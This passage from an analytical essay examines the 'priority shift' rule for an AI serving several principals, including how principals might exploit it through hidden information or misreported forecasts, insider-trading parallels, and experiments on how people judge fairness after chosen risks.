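If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses typically include about 60 heads. The ratio is then 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob is ahead in about 17% of runs after ten tosses, but in less than 2% after 100. The rule finds the better forecaster quickly because the two forecasts are far apart.

Telling good judgment from luck takes longer when the forecasters' predictions are closer together. Suppose the coin is fair and Alice correctly gives heads 50%, while Bob gives it 40%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, she leads by about 7.7 to 1 and holds 88% of the weight. Bob is still ahead after 100 tosses in about 14% of runs. The size of a winner's share is a poor measure of merit, because an Alice who is exactly right typically ends up with less weight than the mistaken Alice in the earlier example, who happened to see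 55 heads.

The number of resolved questions needed to tell skill from luck depends on what we compare the forecaster with. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, as Alice forecast, it typically takes about 37 tosses for the evidence to favor her forecast over Bob's 40% by 20 to 1. Reaching the same odds against a forecast of 50% takes about 150. If the coin lands heads only 55% of the time, it takes about 600 tosses to favor a correct forecast over 50% by 20 to 1. Halving the gap between two forecasts roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed.

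These figures assume that the questions are independent, but real questions often aren't. A hundred forecasts about the prices of different foods may all depend on whether there is a drought. Someone who guesses correctly about the drought could then get most of them right, and the record would look like many separate successes when it was closer to one. If Alice's and Bob's priors treat the prices as unrelated, the rule multiplies the weights once for each price, as if each were independent evidence.

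The number of principals matters too. Suppose 1,000 people share an AI, and each guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions but is 90% sure of every guess. On average, about one of them will get all ten right. That person would start with 0.1% of the weight and typically finish with about a third of it. Their ten confident, correct forecasts look much less impressive once you know that 999 other people were also guessing.

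### How results sway the people judging

Even when people know everything a decision-maker knew, they tend to give too much credit for a good result. Baron and Hershey showed this in five experiments with students (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but on average those seven had still rated the successful decisions higher.

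Students judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than they did. Another experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and students were told that the gambler had no other relevant information. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated gambles that paid off about 10 points higher than identical gambles that didn't.

The experiment closest to the priority shift asked 111 students whether they would let another student make choices for them. The other student had already chosen twice between a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards and a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. Both students won $20 each time the card was red. The 111 students reported how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to let the other student make the next two choices, both before and after learning how the first two had turned out.

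| First deck chosen | Result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | Won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery | Lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary | Won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary | Lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

When the mystery deck came first, the loser had chosen better. A black card from an unknown deck is a reason to switch decks, and a red card is a reason to stay. Both students switched, which made sense only for the one who had lost. The others still became more willing to let the winner choose for them. About half the students didn't change their minds, but the result suggests that people may welcome a shift of influence toward someone who was merely lucky.

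*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought the result should count. Even the 44 who thought it shouldn't gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

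Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people's judgments about whether an act was wrong depended mainly on what the person believed and wanted, while blame and punishment also depended on the harm the person caused. By analogy, people might agree that Alice's forecast was reasonable and still think she should be punished for being wrong.

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, found that outcomes influence people's judgments less when they can compare the lucky and unlucky cases. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him where she left him. Among 196 people who read only one version, those who read about the death judged the mother more harshly on wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. When another 95 people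 read both versions, the vast majority judged the two mothers equally blameworthy. Judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome than the other judgments did.

Kneer and Machery attribute the difference between the first two groups to how likely people thought an accident had been. Those who read about the drowning thought it had been more likely, and so considered the mother more negligent. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, call this reasoning from a result to a person's state of mind "backwards inference". It can be sensible when we know little about the person, as in the epistemic argument, but it is a mistake when we already know what they knew.

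Someone reviewing Alice's 98% could therefore compare her reasoning with Bob's before looking at the tosses. They could also imagine a run with 45 heads, in which Bob holds the 98%. If they would have praised Bob's judgment just as warmly in that case, their praise for Alice is based on how the coin landed rather than on her judgment.

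## Checking who had access to the evidence

Comparing Alice's reasoning with Bob's is fair only if they had the same evidence. Suppose Bob walks past the bakery before the robot starts, sees through the window that the cake is green, and doesn't tell Alice. She still thinks he is only 90% sure of green, and she is 90% sure of red, so she accepts the color bet, which she values at 27. She gets 0. If Bob had told her what he saw, she could have refused the bet and insisted on half the cake, worth 20.

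Bob gains 10 and Alice loses 20 because Bob stays silent. He forecast green, she forecast red, and the cake was green, so the robot's records would look the same if he had never gone near the window.

This breaks the theorem's assumption of common knowledge, because Alice doesn't know what Bob really believes. One sentence from Bob would raise her probability of green from 10% to almost 100%. They would then agree, and the robot's weights wouldn't change. Alice wanted the shift only because she didn't know what Bob knew, which weakens the usual defense that both parties wanted it.

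### Bargaining when one side knows more

Critch's example of the recording software, from the interview with Filan, works the same way. In the full version, the host knows that the company respects nobody's privacy (a detail Critch invented for the example) and that the guest doesn't know this. The guest agrees to the recording, but it also picks up a neighbor's conversations, so the plan harms somebody who never agreed to it. Critch adds that the interview happened because of the guest's false beliefs, since a better-informed guest might have stayed away.

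Hidden information can also prevent people from cooperating. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob will look through the window before he decides, then take the bet if he sees a green cake and ask for an even split if he sees a red one. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake is red, so she now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, which is less than the 20 she gets from always splitting. She should therefore refuse to bet with him, even if her suspicion is wrong.

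Filan doubted that every bargain could be fully informed. For example, Critch knew from a lifetime's experience what talking to Critch is like, and Filan couldn't see how Critch could disclose that before the interview. Critch agreed that informing everyone would take a lot of work, but could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education.

Alice could offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information, as Critch suggested in 2017. She has weight to spare, because once they agree about the color, she gets half the cake as long as her weight stays above 1/3. But Bob gives up half a cake by speaking, so he would want enough extra weight in later decisions to make up for the 10 he loses. More awkwardly, as soon as he offers to trade her a fact about the cake's color, Alice knows that he has looked, so she can turn down the bet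 and ask for half without giving him any weight.

A sale is more likely to work when the information is useful for something besides winning the bet. If Bob knows which of two doctors is better, Alice has a reason to pay for his knowledge, and he has no bet to protect.

Critch also sketched a procedure for settling on beliefs. Each principal says what they would believe in response to each belief the other might hold, and the system looks for a pair of beliefs that are responses to each other. There can be many such pairs. For example, if Alice and Bob each say they would believe whatever the other believes, any shared forecast qualifies, and the system needs another way to choose one.

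### Other ways to be right

Bob might also have paid for better data. Suppose the robot observes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and Bob has bought a service that picks the right answer 80% of the time, so he gives each of its picks a probability of 80%. Alice has no information, so she honestly says 50% every time. If 16 of Bob's 20 answers are right, his weight relative to hers grows by a factor of 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47. If they started with equal weights, Alice is left with 2% of the total, even though she never said anything false or overconfident.

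AI forecasting services have become much better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay out if a given event happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Getting forecasts of that quality used to mean hiring a team, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks.

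Forecasts that are easier to get could make the priority shift less of a problem. If Alice and Bob both believe the same AI forecaster, they agree, and their weights don't change. But if Bob's forecaster is even slightly better, he can still build up a large lead over the course of many questions. He can then use his extra priority to have the robot collect more data for him before the next agreement.

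Filan pointed out that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy a fund that holds the whole stock market. The nearest equivalent for Alice is to adopt Bob's forecasts, which keeps the ratio of their weights fixed. This protects her if she knows what he has forecast and is willing to defer to him. Critch said that index funds wouldn't make someone rich, and copying Bob likewise wouldn't increase Alice's weight relative to his.

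A forecaster may also be able to make a forecast come true. If Bob can pay the baker to use green icing, he can use the color bet to buy the whole cake. He'd do better than with an even split as long as he pays less than 10. Some people make their forecasts come true without meaning to cheat. When a well-known investor predicts that a company will grow, others may invest in it, and their money helps it grow.

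Finally, Bob could leave the cake alone and change what the robot sees. In Critch's original version of the example, Alice and Bob disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, so a green light bulb in the kitchen would be enough for Bob to win. The theorem doesn't require the robot to check whether its observations are misleading.

People can also gain weight by hiding observations from the robot. In the earlier example of a fair coin, Alice thought it would land heads 60% of the time and Bob thought 40%. If 100 tosses come up 50 heads and 50 tails, neither gains any weight. But if Alice can keep the robot from seeing ten of the tails, she ends up ahead by 58 to 1, even though every toss the robot saw was genuine.

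### Why did company leaders forecast AI so well?

Several of these explanations can apply to the same forecasting record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI against 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

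The leaders may have judged well, but they also see models before the public does and decide how much their companies spend on building the next ones. They can affect some of the quantities being forecast fairly directly. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. The leaders of these companies set the prices they charge. Their optimism may also attract the investment that pays for further progress.

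A fourth explanation is that leaders of AI companies tend to be optimistic about AI, and optimistic forecasts happened to do well in this period. Most of the forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve, so being right about that could make many of them accurate at once. It would help to compare the leaders' accuracy on questions that they could neither influence nor see the answers to in advance, such as a rival's results.

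Todd's own record is easier to interpret. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speedup would last, and easy to misread how quickly benchmark scores rise. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone could have made those corrections from public data, so the improvement probably reflects better judgment.

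Suppose AI companies and the public shared an AI that followed the shifting rule. Once it observed how fast AI improved, it would give company leaders priority over the public, based on these forecasts. That would be hard to defend if the leaders' forecasts were more accurate mainly because they had seen unreleased models.

### The comparison with insider trading

Laws against insider trading have long dealt with a similar problem. In the interview, Filan suggested that an AI that rewarded people for what they knew would also reward a kind of insider trading, and Critch agreed.

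Defenders of insider trading argue that it brings private information into prices sooner, which benefits everyone who relies on them. They add that a ban is hard to enforce because a regulator has to establish what a trader knew. Opponents reply that outsiders lose money even when they judge the public evidence well, and may leave the market if they expect to keep losing. Insiders also have a reason to keep a secret longer if they can profit from it, and officials who can bet on their own decisions have a reason to make worse ones.

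The argument about prices is probably the best one for letting insiders trade, but it barely applies to the priority shift. In a market, everyone else can learn some of what an insider knows from the price. Alice doesn't learn from Bob in this way, because the robot plans for her using her own beliefs, updated only on what the robot observes. When Bob wins the cake, he is rewarded for information that didn't help her. The argument does support giving Bob more *forecast* weight.

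Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that people who trade securities in the US generally break the law if they use important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust. US commodities law, which also covers regulated prediction markets, is less restrictive. Traders have no general duty to disclose what they know, and trading on nonpublic information is usually unlawful only if the trader obtained it by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source. Some prediction markets have stricter rules of their own.

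By that standard, Bob may look through a shop window and keep what he sees to himself, but may not use something the baker told him in confidence. This seems too lenient for people who share a robot. Traders in a market are mostly strangers with opposed interests, and each can walk away after the trade. The same agent acts for both Alice and Bob, possibly for years, so they are more like business partners, and we expect partners to tell each other such things.

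Levin and colleagues also distinguish "informational risk", where someone misuses confidential information, from "structural risk", where someone bets on an event they can influence. Both came up in 2026. A letter from the Office of Congressman Chris Pappas (2026) describes a trader who won 93% of their bets on unannounced US and Israeli military operations against Iran and made nearly $1 million. The letter's signatories saw this as a sign of access to government secrets, but under the shifting rule the same record would have given the trader more priority. If one principal gives 93% probability to its answer on each of 14 such questions, the others give 50%, and that principal is right 13 times, its weight grows about 450-fold relative to each of the others.

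The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry that month because of suspicious bets on the war and on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Roll Call's *Prediction markets put under spotlight by House Oversight panel* (2026). In its November announcement, in The Highland County Press' *House Oversight Committee releases memorandum on insider trading risks in prediction markets*, the committee said that existing insider trading laws apply to these markets and that the platforms themselves had found suspicious trades.

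Lawmakers disagreed about how broadly to ban betting on prediction markets. According to Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026), the Senate barred senators and their aides from these markets in April. In June, a House committee voted 5 to 4 for a narrower bill, which would stop members of Congress and their spouses and dependent children from betting on government actions, political outcomes, or events they learn about through their work. Democrats on the committee wanted a total ban that also covered staff and candidates. The chairman, a Republican, objected that a broad ban might punish a member whose teenager bets on a ball game.

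Regulators and companies focused more on detection. Stephanie (2026) reports in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued that transparent trading helps expose insiders. From January 2027, exchanges will have to report more data to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US. Tupikova (2026) notes in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that they will also have to collect data on traders' identities.

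A robot shared by Alice and Bob raises a dispute much like the one about the ban. If Bob works at the bakery, the robot could ignore the color of cakes when it updates the weights and keep using all other observations. Under this narrow rule, somebody has to decide which observations relate to the bakery. A broad rule that froze the weights would be simpler, but it would also prevent every other bet that Alice and Bob wanted to make.

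### Does rewarding accuracy make people honest?

The best argument for rewarding accuracy, even when some of it comes from better access to evidence, is that it gives people a reason to learn about the world and to report what they believe. Critch similarly said that the stock market rewards effort that makes people better at prediction.

He has a reason to learn the cake's color, but only until the robot starts. By his own forecast, a secret look through the window raises what he expects to get from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, because he can still ask for an even split if the cake turns out to be red. But he also has a reason to hide what he sees, and if he does, nobody else learns anything from his look.

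It is harder to say whether the rule rewards honesty. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought the rule eliminates cheating, since principals benefit from supplying a model that explains the observations well. Another doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

The first reviewer is right about a principal who values every doubling of weight equally. In the cases below, Alice reports honestly and starts with the same weight as Bob. If Bob thinks there is a 75% chance of green, reporting 75% gives him the highest expected logarithm of his weight relative to Alice's. But when the robot divides a single cake, Bob cares only about whether his weight ends up above 2/3 or below 1/3, so he may do better by lying, especially if he knows what Alice has reported.

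| Alice's forecast | Bob's real forecast | What Bob reports | Green cake | Red cake | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% red | 75% green | 75% green | Split | All to Alice | 15 |
| 60% red | 75% green | 85% green | All to Bob | All to Alice | 22.5 |
| 90% red | 90% red | 90% red | Split | Split | 20 |
| 90% red | 90% red | 50% red | All to Bob | Split | 21 |

In the first pair, if Bob is honest, he falls just short of the weight he needs to win a green cake, and he still gets nothing if the cake is red. He gains 7.5 by exaggerating. In the second pair, Bob agrees with Alice completely but pretends to have no idea. He keeps his half if the cake is red and gets all of it if the cake is green. In effect, Alice has made a losing bet with someone who agrees with her, and she expects 18 instead of 20.

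Such tricks work less well when the robot makes many decisions. If Bob keeps pretending to have no idea and nine of the next ten cakes are red, his weight relative to Alice's ends up at about a fortieth of what it would have been if he had been honest. If he keeps saying 85% when he believes 75%, and 75 of 100 cakes are green, it ends up at about a thirtieth. Honest reporting is therefore most worthwhile over a long series of small decisions, and least worthwhile when one early decision matters more than all the others.

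The rule also doesn't penalize lies that the robot never tests, and Critch lists two. Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without the robot so that Bob offers her a higher starting weight. The principals might also misstate their beliefs to make the robot's decisions seem more important to them than they are. For example, Bob could claim to believe that a late dinner will make him ill. If the robot therefore always serves him first, it never finds out whether a late dinner would make him ill.

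The case is even harder if Bob has already seen that the cake is green. To get the most weight he should report 100%, but Alice might then ask how he can be so sure. Reporting 90% still wins him the whole cake and doesn't alarm her. If the principals' reports were secret, he could safely tell the robot the truth, but the theorem requires Alice to know his forecast.

### Checks before and after the weights move

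A judge can begin with disclosure. Before the robot starts, each principal should answer the following questions in front of the others:

1. What have you already seen of the events that the AI is going to observe?
2. What data or forecasts have you paid for, and could the others get them?
3. Can you, or anyone who works for you, affect those events?
4. Can you affect which of them the AI sees, or how they look to it?

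Checking who had access to the evidence requires much less than a full account of what everyone knows, so it avoids most of the burden that worries Filan. If Bob admits that he has looked at the cake, Alice will know not to bet, even if he doesn't say what color it is.

The next step is to pool the evidence before anyone fixes the weights. Critch told Filan that the published work completely lacks this step, and hoped that others would design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI to share information, perhaps with a small reward for whoever had it first. Sharing information may resolve more disagreements than people think. In Critch's experience, when people who seem to disagree persistently talk for longer, they always turn out to have misunderstood each other or to have different information.

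In one of Critch's examples of a misunderstanding, two people disagree about whether a lack of privacy from AI systems would leave people distressed, but only one of them counts feeling a bit sweaty as distress. If an AI judged whose prediction came true, the result might depend on whose definition it used. The principals should therefore agree on what would count as each outcome before they forecast it.

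Alice and Bob might both vote to keep the curtain closed rather than pool their evidence. If they look through the window together, they'll agree about the color and split the cake, and each will lose the extra 7 they expected from the bet. Keeping it closed is acceptable if they understand the bet and neither can peek, since they have then chosen to gamble on equal terms. A designer has much more reason to insist on pooling when only one of them can look, or when they are deciding for other people.

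Sometimes the robot will only discover an unfair advantage later. It can then remove a tainted observation by dividing the ratio of the weights by the factor that observation contributed. If Bob gained a 9 to 1 lead from a cake he had secretly seen, removing that observation makes the weights equal again. To do this, the robot needs a record of every observation and forecast. If Bob's advantage affected too many observations to separate, the robot would have to go back to the starting weights.

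Correcting the weights doesn't give Alice back her half of the cake. If the robot gave her the next two cakes whole, she would have 60 after three cakes, the same as from three even splits. Bob would have 30, half of what he would have had by being honest. Some such penalty is necessary, because if he lost only what he had gained, he would still benefit from cheating whenever he had a chance of getting away with it. Under the House committee's bill, a trader would likewise lose more than the net gain, because there would also be a fine of $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater.

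Bob's advantage may also be innocent, for example if he has a barometer and assumed that everyone did. The robot should still correct the weights, but it has no reason to penalize him. If he had disclosed the barometer at the start and Alice had bet against him anyway, her loss should stand.

The right to a reset would give anyone whose judgment loses weight a motive to accuse the winner of hiding something. The principals can limit this by judging such accusations against their written disclosures. Alice would then have to show that one of Bob's answers was false or incomplete, not just that his predictions came true.

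## How people judge losses from chosen risks

Even if Bob's disclosures were complete and Alice's loss therefore stands, she may still think the result unfair and want to end the arrangement. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely also doubted that they would accept the rule Desai and colleagues describe. The reviewer thought people often prefer a fair plan that isn't Pareto-optimal to a Pareto-optimal one that unfairly favors someone else. The reviewer called the paper "conceptually genius" but still had this doubt after reading the reply.

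The reviewer cited no evidence for the objection, which is more worrying after a loss than during the negotiation. Before the cake arrives, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the color bet, so neither thinks it favors the other. Alice will think it unfairly favors Bob only once the cake turns out to be green.

Economists study such reactions with *spectator experiments*. Some participants earn money, partly by luck, and others, the spectators, decide how to divide it among the earners. The spectators gain nothing from how the money is divided, so their choices are good evidence of what they think is fair.

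### Dividing the winnings of strangers

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) reported what they believed was the first experiment on whether people judge risk-taking by the opportunities everyone had beforehand or by what they ended up with. Many participants considered only the opportunities, but most favored some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to different choices. These findings held for both impartial spectators and people with their own money at stake.

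Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues built on this design in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution* (2025). They had 719 people choose online between 100 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid 300 or nothing. Then 353 students in Cologne divided the earnings of pairs of these people. In the simplest version, where only chance determined the result and nobody else was affected, the students reduced the inequality in 45% of unequal pairs and left it unchanged in 52%.

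Most of the students followed one of four patterns. The percentages cover all three versions of the experiment.

| Type of spectator | Share | Two gamblers with 300 and 0 | Cautious person with 100, gambler with 0 | Gambler with 300, cautious person with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 23% | No change | No change | No change |
| Egalitarian | 18% | 150 each | 50 each | 200 each |
| Choice egalitarian | 29% | 150 each | No change | No change |
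| Insurer | 22% | Helps the loser | Helps the loser | No change |

Libertarians and choice egalitarians let people who avoided the risk keep exactly what they had. Bortolotti and colleagues were the first to identify another type, insurers, who take tokens from cautious people to help gamblers who lost but give cautious people nothing when gamblers win.

Alice and Bob both accepted the color bet, so they most resemble the two gamblers. Only the libertarians would clearly let Bob keep the whole cake. The other three types, who make up about 69% of the students, would give Alice some of it. Their view supports the reviewer. But someone could reply that Alice and Bob didn't make the same choice, because she backed red and he backed green.

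### How much of a choice is enough?

Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2022), in *Choice and Personal Responsibility*, tested whether picking a color makes a difference. They had 422 students in Norway unscramble sentences for half an hour. A draw from an urn with equal numbers of yellow and green balls then determined whether each student earned 800 kroner (about $135) or nothing. Finally, each student acted as a spectator for a winner and a loser.

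Some of the students made no choice before the draw. Others picked the color that would pay them, which couldn't affect their chances. A third group chose between the lottery and a sure 25 kroner, which hardly anyone would prefer. Cappelen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 5,757 members of the Norwegian public, who judged online workers with $8 at stake.

| What the winner and loser had chosen | Students who split equally | Members of the public who split equally | Members of the public who gave the loser nothing |
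|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 78% | 5% |
| A color | 42% | 61% | 11% |
| The lottery over a tiny sure payment | 47% | 58% | 17% |

Neither picking a color nor accepting the lottery makes people responsible for the result under the conditions that Cappelen and colleagues took from Vallentyne, because the color didn't change the odds and turning down the lottery would have cost too much. Yet both choices made spectators much more willing to leave the loser with less. In one version, the only alternative to the lottery was to lose 25 cents, and spectators still accepted about two and a half times as much inequality as when the workers made no choice.

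Most spectators understood the lottery. About 82% said that workers who picked a color had no control over their earnings, the same proportion as for workers who made no choice. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were just as affected, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result. The spectators seem to have believed that making a choice matters morally even when it changes nothing.

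Contrary to the reviewer's objection, this suggests that people may accept a shift in priority too easily. Suppose Alice agreed to the rule only because she would otherwise have had no robot. Many people might still hold her to it, much as they would if she had turned down equal weights. They might be even stricter if they thought Bob was good at predicting cakes, a kind of skill that isn't possible with a fair draw from an urn.

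### When one choice affects everything else

Under a priority shift, Alice can lose her say over dinner because of a forecast about cake. An experiment from the United States gives some reason to doubt that people would object to this.

Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen (2015), in *Luck, choice and responsibility*, let spectators redistribute money between two people who each faced a risk they could control and a risk they couldn't. Some equalized everything, some equalized nothing, and many equalized partly. These moderate spectators cared more about what a person had chosen than about why that person was poor. Whether they compensated someone for uncontrollable bad luck depended on that person's choice about the controllable risk, even though the two risks were independent.

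If Alice takes the color bet and later falls ill through no fault of her own, she will need the robot more than Bob does. Spectators of this kind might still want the robot to help her less because she once gambled on a cake. Mollerstrom and colleagues observe that no fairness view in the earlier literature accounts for this pattern. It is also hard to defend, since the cake has nothing to do with her illness.

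A designer who asks people whether the shift seems reasonable should therefore ask separately about the cake and about everything else. People who say Alice should live with the result may be thinking only of the bet. If they also accept her loss of influence over dinner, they may be holding her responsible for more than the bet, as Mollerstrom's spectators did, and the designer would want to know why.

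### Losses that another person causes

In the other two versions of their experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues added a third person who benefited from the gamble. If it succeeded, the gambler and the third person each got 300. If it failed, the gambler got nothing and the third person got 600. In one version chance determined the outcome, and in the other the third person chose whether to share the money or keep it all.

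Bortolotti and colleagues measured the inequality within each pair of stakeholders on a scale from 0, where both have equal shares, to 1, where one has everything. Inequality averaged 0.83 before the spectators intervened.

| Version | Inequality after redistribution |
|---|---|
| Chance decides, nobody else affected | 0.52 |
| Chance decides, third person benefits | 0.48 |
| Third person decides | 0.41 |

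The first two results are too close to tell apart statistically, so somebody else's gain mattered little, and less than somebody having let the gambler down. Insurers were the most common type in that last version, at 32%. A follow-up study found that uncertainty about what the third person would do couldn't explain the difference.

People would probably sympathize more with Alice if Bob had secretly looked through the bakery window than if both had guessed. But the experiment doesn't show how they would treat Bob. The spectators could move money only between gamblers and cautious people, and the third person kept the 600 whatever they decided, so they never had the chance to take back money that one person had gained from another's loss.

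It may also be unclear whether Bob looked. Bortolotti and colleagues cite earlier work in which suspicions of cheating made people's fairness judgments more polarized. If the household never finds out, it might split between those who want to take the whole cake away from Bob and those who want to leave him alone.

Some people might not try to learn how a result came about. Dong and Huang (2022) let people who were redistributing money make some effort to learn whether the recipients had had unequal opportunities. A substantial number declined, though they were optimistic about the social norm of seeking this information. Their willingness to let a result stand is therefore only weak evidence that they would have approved of how it came about.

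### Why the results may not carry over

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they leave out disagreement. In Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, everyone knew that the urn contained equal numbers of each color. Bortolotti and colleagues showed spectators only pairs who faced the same odds or, in the version where a person decided, held the same beliefs. The priority shift happens only in mixed pairs, which Bortolotti and colleagues say could be interesting but would make the results harder to interpret.

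The losses were also small and one-off. A loser who went home without $8 had no less say in anything afterwards, whereas a principal who loses priority may get less of what they want for years. It would be a mistake to assume that people view the two losses the same way.

The cake case differs in two other ways. Bob has an agreement that promises him the whole cake if it is green, whereas the people whose money the spectators divided learned the details of the redistribution only after choosing. Spectators might be reluctant to break Bob's agreement. But splitting the cake also raises the total utility from 30 to 40, whereas redistributing tokens left their total the same, so spectators who care about the total would have an extra reason to help Alice.

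Small changes in presentation can alter the percentages a great deal. In *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, the share of spectators who left the money where it was rose from 12.3% to 38.0% when that option was more prominent, although the possible divisions were the same. The finding that about 69% of students in Cologne would probably help Alice is therefore a rough guide at best, and other countries may differ too. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied the acceptance of inequality among more than 65,000 people, which shows that researchers can run such experiments on a global scale.

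### An experiment that would test the shift

A better test would begin with a real disagreement. Pairs of strangers could forecast whether it will rain in a certain town next Saturday, see each other's forecasts and discuss them. Only pairs who still disagreed would continue. For example, one member might be 90% sure of rain and the other 90% sure of dry weather.

Each pair would then share a fund that pays $4 in each of nine rounds. The two people start with equal weights, and after Saturday the better forecaster has 90% of the weight. If the fund divides each payment in proportion to the weights, the better forecaster receives $32.40 in total and the other receives $3.60. The shifting rule would divide the payments this way for people who value every doubling of a payment equally. Spectators could change the division at any point.

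Three comparison groups would show which features of the shift people object to:

1. Some pairs receive the same $32.40 and $3.60 all at once. If spectators help these losers less, they probably mind a lasting loss more than a single loss of the same size.
2. Some pairs bet on a draw from an urn instead of the weather. If spectators treat these losers differently, it matters to them that the two people disagreed.
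3. In some pairs, one member secretly sees a professional weather forecast. Spectators could find this out with a little effort, which would show how many of them bother to check.

For the third group, the experimenters could use a method from *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024). Participants in that experiment made a decision for someone who didn't know the probability of getting nothing from one of the options. Their decision could count only if that person would have preferred a particular option when fully informed. In the weather experiment, the experimenters could tell spectators whether the loser would have refused the bet after seeing the professional forecast.

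The timing of the question matters too. In *Chance versus choice*, Bone, Crosetto and colleagues had people choose compensation rules in advance, either as group members who didn't know their own place in the group or as outsiders. In the weather experiment, half the spectators could choose a rule before Saturday and the other half afterwards. If the first half approved of the shift and the second half kept undoing it, people would probably adopt the rule and then abandon it.

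Losers should also be able to close the fund, which would cost a loser 40 cents a round and the winner $3.60. If many losers did this, the reviewer's worry would be well founded. Money paid in installments still isn't quite the same as influence, so a further version could use the weights to decide which tasks the two people have to do together.

### What acceptance can show

Such an experiment would help a designer predict whether people will stay in an arrangement after losing. It would also be relevant to consent, because if most people refuse the rule once someone explains it, a designer can't assume that users who never read the manual would have agreed to it.

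It is harder to settle whether the rule is fair by looking at observers' judgments. Suppose Alice is already under the rule, and the robot's maker adds a screen where she must press a red or green button before the first cake. Her choice has no effect. Judging by Cappelen and colleagues' results, observers might well become more willing to leave her without cake, even though the screen doesn't make the rule fairer.

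One could object that philosophers also rely on people's intuitions. Arneson, for example, appeals to our sense that society needn't undo a freely chosen game of chance. The spectators had thought about the case and understood the lottery, so perhaps Vallentyne's conditions are wrong and even an empty choice makes people responsible. But someone would still have to explain why, and counting how many people agree doesn't do that.

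A rule's unpopularity is also a poor test of whether it is fair. If most losers in the weather experiment closed the fund, that would be a strong practical reason to soften the rule, but they might only be angry about losing a bet they had understood and would have been happy to win.

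## Setting the rule for an AI shared by a household

Critch's first paper on the priority shift describes a couple who buy a robot and give it conflicting commands, so it has to strike a compromise. If the couple can't agree on how it should do that, each may buy a separate robot, which Critch thinks could lead to disputes between the robots.

Buying a second robot to avoid sharing one is expensive. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes Neo, a robot that runs for only four hours on a charge. Suppose Alice and Bob share one, and it divides its time in proportion to their priority weights. With equal weights, each gets two hours per charge. If Alice has 98% of the weight, Bob gets less than five minutes.

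A household has few members, so they can easily discuss the rule and change it. Most of its decisions are small, but they come often. If Alice and Bob disagree about ten things a day, as people who live together might, the robot will have watched 100 disagreements in ten days. In the earlier example of 100 tosses of a fair coin, there was about a 37% chance that luck alone would leave one of them with at least 98% of the weight, so a couple could reach that point within two weeks of getting the robot.

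Members of a household are rarely equal. One may earn more, pay for the robot, and know much more about how it works. A couple could give the buyer a higher starting weight, but the buyer can probably also afford better forecasts, so having money would raise their weight twice. Children and guests may have to live with the rule without having agreed to it.

Adults can leave, but they give something up. According to Google, people who remove themselves from a home in its app lose access to the home's devices. If they still live in the house, that includes the thermostats, alarms, locks and cameras that the other person set up. Moving out is much harder. So if Bob stays after losing most of his weight in the AI's decisions, that is weak evidence that he accepts the result.

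### How current assistants handle disagreement

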